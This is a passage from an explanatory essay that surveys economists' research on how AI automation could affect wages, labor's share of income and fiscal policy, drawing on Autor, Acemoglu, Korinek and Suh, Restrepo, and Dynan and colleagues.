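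Autor has since refined his argument in *Expertise* (2025), written with Neil Thompson. They studied four decades of changes in US occupations and found that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. Automation took over the simple parts of accounting clerks' work. The remaining work required more expertise, so wages rose but fewer people could do the job. Inventory clerks instead lost the expert parts of their work, so more people could do the job and wages fell.

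This exposes a tension in the 2024 essay. If AI makes a well-paid occupation easier to enter, newcomers may earn more than they did before, but the occupation will tend to pay less. AI could still help the middle class, but at the expense of people already in those jobs.

### A joint proposal

Acemoglu and Autor set out a shared position with the economist Simon Johnson in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026). They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They compare several kinds of technology and conclude that only the kind that creates new tasks requiring new expertise is clearly pro-worker. Fiber-optic cable, for example, gave electricians a new skill to learn and charge for.

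The three economists are more cautious about tools that let less expert workers do what experts already do, which Autor championed in 2024. They call these tools "expertise-leveling" and consider their overall effect on workers ambiguous. Ride-hailing apps, for example, made it unnecessary to know a city's streets, and far more people could drive for a living, but the earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the average US worker's income in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

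In their invented example, an airline buys AI for its mechanics. One tool shows untrained people which screws to turn, so the airline no longer has to pay for a mechanic's skills. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, which makes them more useful but also lets junior mechanics compete with veterans. A third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no existing workers to undercut. The authors admit that tools like the third may be rare.

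They believe that companies invest too little in pro-worker AI. Managers may prefer automation because it weakens workers' bargaining power, even when it does little for output. AI developers have built their businesses around selling automation, and many of them want machines that surpass people at everything. This is plausible, but the authors describe their evidence that companies are neglecting profitable alternatives as anecdotal. They also have no wage data for one of their main real examples, an assistant for electricians and engineers from the French company Schneider Electric. The assistant reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports.

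Acemoglu and colleagues consider nine policy directions. The most practical is probably to start with health care and education, where governments pay for much of the work and can therefore influence which tools hospitals and schools buy. They would also tax hiring and automation more equally, because US tax law now favors software and equipment over workers. Other ideas include research grants, competitive prizes, antitrust enforcement, AI experts in government, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and legal protection for people whose work companies use to train it.

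The last idea is to loosen occupational licensing, and Autor's thesis depends on this more than on the others. A nurse cannot prescribe a drug if the law allows only doctors to do so, however good the AI is. The American Medical Association has resisted wider powers for nurse practitioners for decades, and the three economists expect such fights to become more common as AI enables more people to do experts' work.

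## What happens to wages and policy if AI can do every task?

If AI could do every task, competition would hold wages down to the cost of having a machine do the same work, and workers' share of national income would shrink toward zero. Korinek and Suh's model and a more recent competing model both produce these results. Total output would be far larger, so governments could afford to compensate workers. Economists have begun to work out how to raise and distribute the money.

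### When labor stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh measure a task's complexity by the computing power a machine needs to do it, so machines take over the least complex tasks first. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but takes a lot of computing power, far more than adding up numbers.

The tasks here are very small parts of a job, such as recalling a theory, preparing slides or reading students' faces when teaching an economics class. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine such tasks, so machines that can do all of them could also do any new kind of work. This is a strong assumption, and it rules out much of what Autor hopes for.

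Labor stays scarce as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below

(K/L) / (1 + K/L),

where K/L is capital per worker, in units that can each replace one worker. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units per worker, which puts the limit at 4.6/5.6 = 82%. At the start machines do 60.8% of tasks, so each automated task gets 4.6/0.608 = 7.6 units of capital, while each human task gets only 1/0.392 = 2.6 units of labor. At 82% the two are equal. Beyond that point there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can usefully absorb, some of them work alongside machines, and everyone earns what a unit of capital earns.

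If capital per worker never changed, their formulas would give these results.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) | Labor share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Wages therefore hit bottom while people are still indispensable for almost a fifth of all tasks.

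### The race between automation and capital

In reality, capital would grow, because automation raises its return and encourages investment. More capital raises the limit, which would be 90% with 9.2 units of capital per worker. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow in the long run if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks faster, automation outpaces investment and wages fall to the return on capital.

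Wages grow fastest when the human share shrinks by 9% a year. Between 9% and 18% they grow more slowly than output, so labor's share of income tends to zero. (The March 2024 text has it tending to one, which is inconsistent with the growth rates given there.)

All this assumes that some human tasks always remain. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually do every task and wages collapse, however much people save. The condition for wages to rise forever is slow automation in the Korinek and Suh abstract on the NBER's website, but a thick enough "tail" of very complex tasks in the March 2024 abstract. These conditions are much the same in the model, because with a thicker tail each advance in computing automates fewer of the remaining tasks.

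Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Economic growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual: human share of tasks shrinks 1% a year | About 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Eventually 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before AGI arrives |
| AGI in 5 years | Eventually 18% a year, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation, with many hard tasks left over | Fast at first, then slower | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

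The 5-year and 20-year figures come from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The authors call the simulations a "numerical illustration," and they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The 18% growth rate depends on an assumed productivity parameter of 0.5, meaning that once machines do everything, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Subtracting 0.04 for impatience and 0.10 for depreciation, then dividing by 2 for people's reluctance to postpone consumption, gives 0.18. With a parameter of 0.3, growth would be 8%. Wages would also collapse more easily, because the same parameter determines how fast automation can proceed before they do.

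Three extensions of the model change the outlook for wages. If production also needs a fixed resource such as land or minerals, labor eventually stops being scarce even under business as usual, after about 25 years in one example. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so fast that wages rise again after a collapse. If society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, wages can keep growing. However, holding automation back to maximize wage growth eventually means giving up almost all of the output that AGI would have made possible.

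### Restrepo's more hopeful account

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines AGI as knowing how to do all work with a finite amount of computing power. He separates work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or the arts. Machines eventually take part in all essential work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because their wages are too low to justify spending scarce computing power on it. No worker can earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

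Yet Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy employs workers where they add most to output, so as a group they cannot earn less than they would by leaving.

Restrepo's "before" is an economy with no computing power at all, so his result is less reassuring than it sounds. In Korinek and Suh's model, similarly, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy without machines. Workers in that model lose 64% because they start from a wage that machines have already raised. They could keep that wage in a separate zone only if they took their machines with them, but each machine earns about three times as much elsewhere after full automation. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other finite resources.

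The two models also differ on growth. In Restrepo's, output grows as fast as computing power, or somewhat faster if AI does science too, but growth never becomes explosive. In Korinek and Suh's, automated research can lead to explosive growth because a richer economy invests more in machines, which then do more research. Restrepo's model leaves out this feedback because it takes the growth of computing power as given.

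Restrepo is more worried about the transition. If computing power is the bottleneck, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the bottleneck is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, while workers whose tasks can't yet be automated earn large premiums. Restrepo has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

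### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, extends only to 2030. Anthropic published it through its Anthropic Institute in September 2026. In its scenarios, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and workers who lose those jobs look for others, for example in construction.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
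|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

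The authors don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Their inputs for mid-2026 imply that AI affects about 1.4% of tasks so far, so the extreme scenario requires that share to grow twentyfold in three and a half years.

Other workers gain in every scenario because AI cannot do their jobs and the economy needs more of what they produce. Full AGI with capable robots would be able to do those jobs too, but the scenarios leave out robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

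In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined.

The wage results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% above its no-AI path, but it would be 9.2% below that path if the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns. The paper has no measurement of this response. The split between lower pay and lost jobs is also uncertain. If wages for cognitive work adjusted immediately, they would fall by 42%, with hardly any extra unemployment.

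Answers from 10,980 US adults surveyed in August 2026, when run through the model, gave a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. This result is useful as a measure of public expectations but is weak evidence of what AI will do.

### Korinek's policy agenda

Korinek's 2024 policy paper explains the stakes by asking which input is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution it was land, and population grew until most people could only just survive. Industry then made machines plentiful while the number of workers grew slowly, so labor became the bottleneck and its pay rose about 20-fold along with output. With AGI and capable robots, machines could substitute for labor itself:

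Y = A × F(K, L + M),

where M is the new machines. Building more of them would have the same effect as adding workers.

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so trade with machines will benefit both sides. Korinek answers that comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade but not a good wage. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. He does expect some demand for human workers to last, such as in child care, sports, religion and the oversight of AI, though he thinks much of it will fade.

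His eight challenges are income distribution, education, social and political stability, macroeconomic policy, competition policy, intellectual property, the environment, and global governance of AI.

Distributing income is difficult because pensions, unemployment benefits and, in many countries, health insurance depend on having worked. Korinek suggests income that does not depend on work, such as a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. A rich country could compensate its workers with a small part of the extra output. Poorer countries that rely on cheap labor could lose their main advantage, and no existing global institution could compensate them on the scale needed.

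Korinek expects the financial return to a degree to fall. In the early experiments, AI helped weaker workers most. He takes this as the first sign that expertise is losing value, whereas Autor saw a chance for more people to do expert work. Until AGI arrives, Korinek would teach students to work with AI and to recognize when it needs human judgment. After that, education would matter mainly for citizenship and for jobs that people want a human to do. Universities would face falling demand but would still have to employ tenured professors in fields that may no longer matter.

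Central banks judge inflation pressure partly by unemployment. That would be a poor guide in an economy that needs hardly any workers, so they might instead track how intensively firms use computers and robots. Spending could shift from household consumption to investment in AI. Governments would also have to replace the revenue from wage taxes just as more people needed support.

If Acemoglu is right that AI will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in a decade, planning for AI that can do every task may be premature, and governments have more urgent problems. Korinek proposes planning by scenario, testing how each policy would perform under different rates of progress, and he argues that the challenges point in the right direction even if AGI is not near. This is a good case for inexpensive research but a weaker one for costly changes now, because scenarios without probabilities cannot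 show whether the changes are worth the expense.

### Taxes and budgets

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make parts of the agenda more concrete in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, which divides the problem of replacing wage taxes into two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labor, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so consumption taxes can become the main source of revenue. In the second, autonomous AGI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources for themselves, so taxing human consumption may no longer raise enough.

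In the second stage, which is highly speculative, governments would tax the AGI systems. The two economists treat this as a harvesting problem, like managing a fishery. Taking more today leaves less to grow, so the right tax rate depends on how much people care about the future.

The guidance for the first stage is more practical. *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood's (2026) summary for the Brookings Institution, stresses the difference between AI services that people consume and AI that businesses use as productive capital. Taxing AI used as capital discourages investment. In Korinek and Suh's model, that could also hurt workers, because their wages depend on capital keeping up with automation.

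Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate what AI would do to the US federal budget over 30 years. Official projections have federal debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175%. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion, debt would be 39 percentage points lower. However, 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security payments to people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. If Congress let spending keep pace with GDP, as it roughly has for many programs, most of the improvement would disappear.

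In their most disruptive scenario, AI adds one percentage point to productivity growth, unemployment rises by 2 points, labor force participation falls by 4, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Debt falls by 49 points relative to the projection. It would fall by 94 points if the richest fifth received part of that income as wages, because the authors assume a 15% tax rate on the new capital income, compared with 25.9% on that group's income overall. A government that didn't change its tax system would therefore lose much of the revenue it needed to help displaced workers.

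Dynan and colleagues consider wage insurance for workers who find new jobs at lower pay. An earlier US program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Studies found that it helped people return to work without noticeably lowering their long-run earnings. Wage insurance would do little for people who cannot find any job. Options for them include a universal basic income (UBI), public jobs and public ownership of businesses. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans what they would prefer if machines did almost all paid work. Guaranteed public jobs were preferred by 39% and a UBI by 31%.
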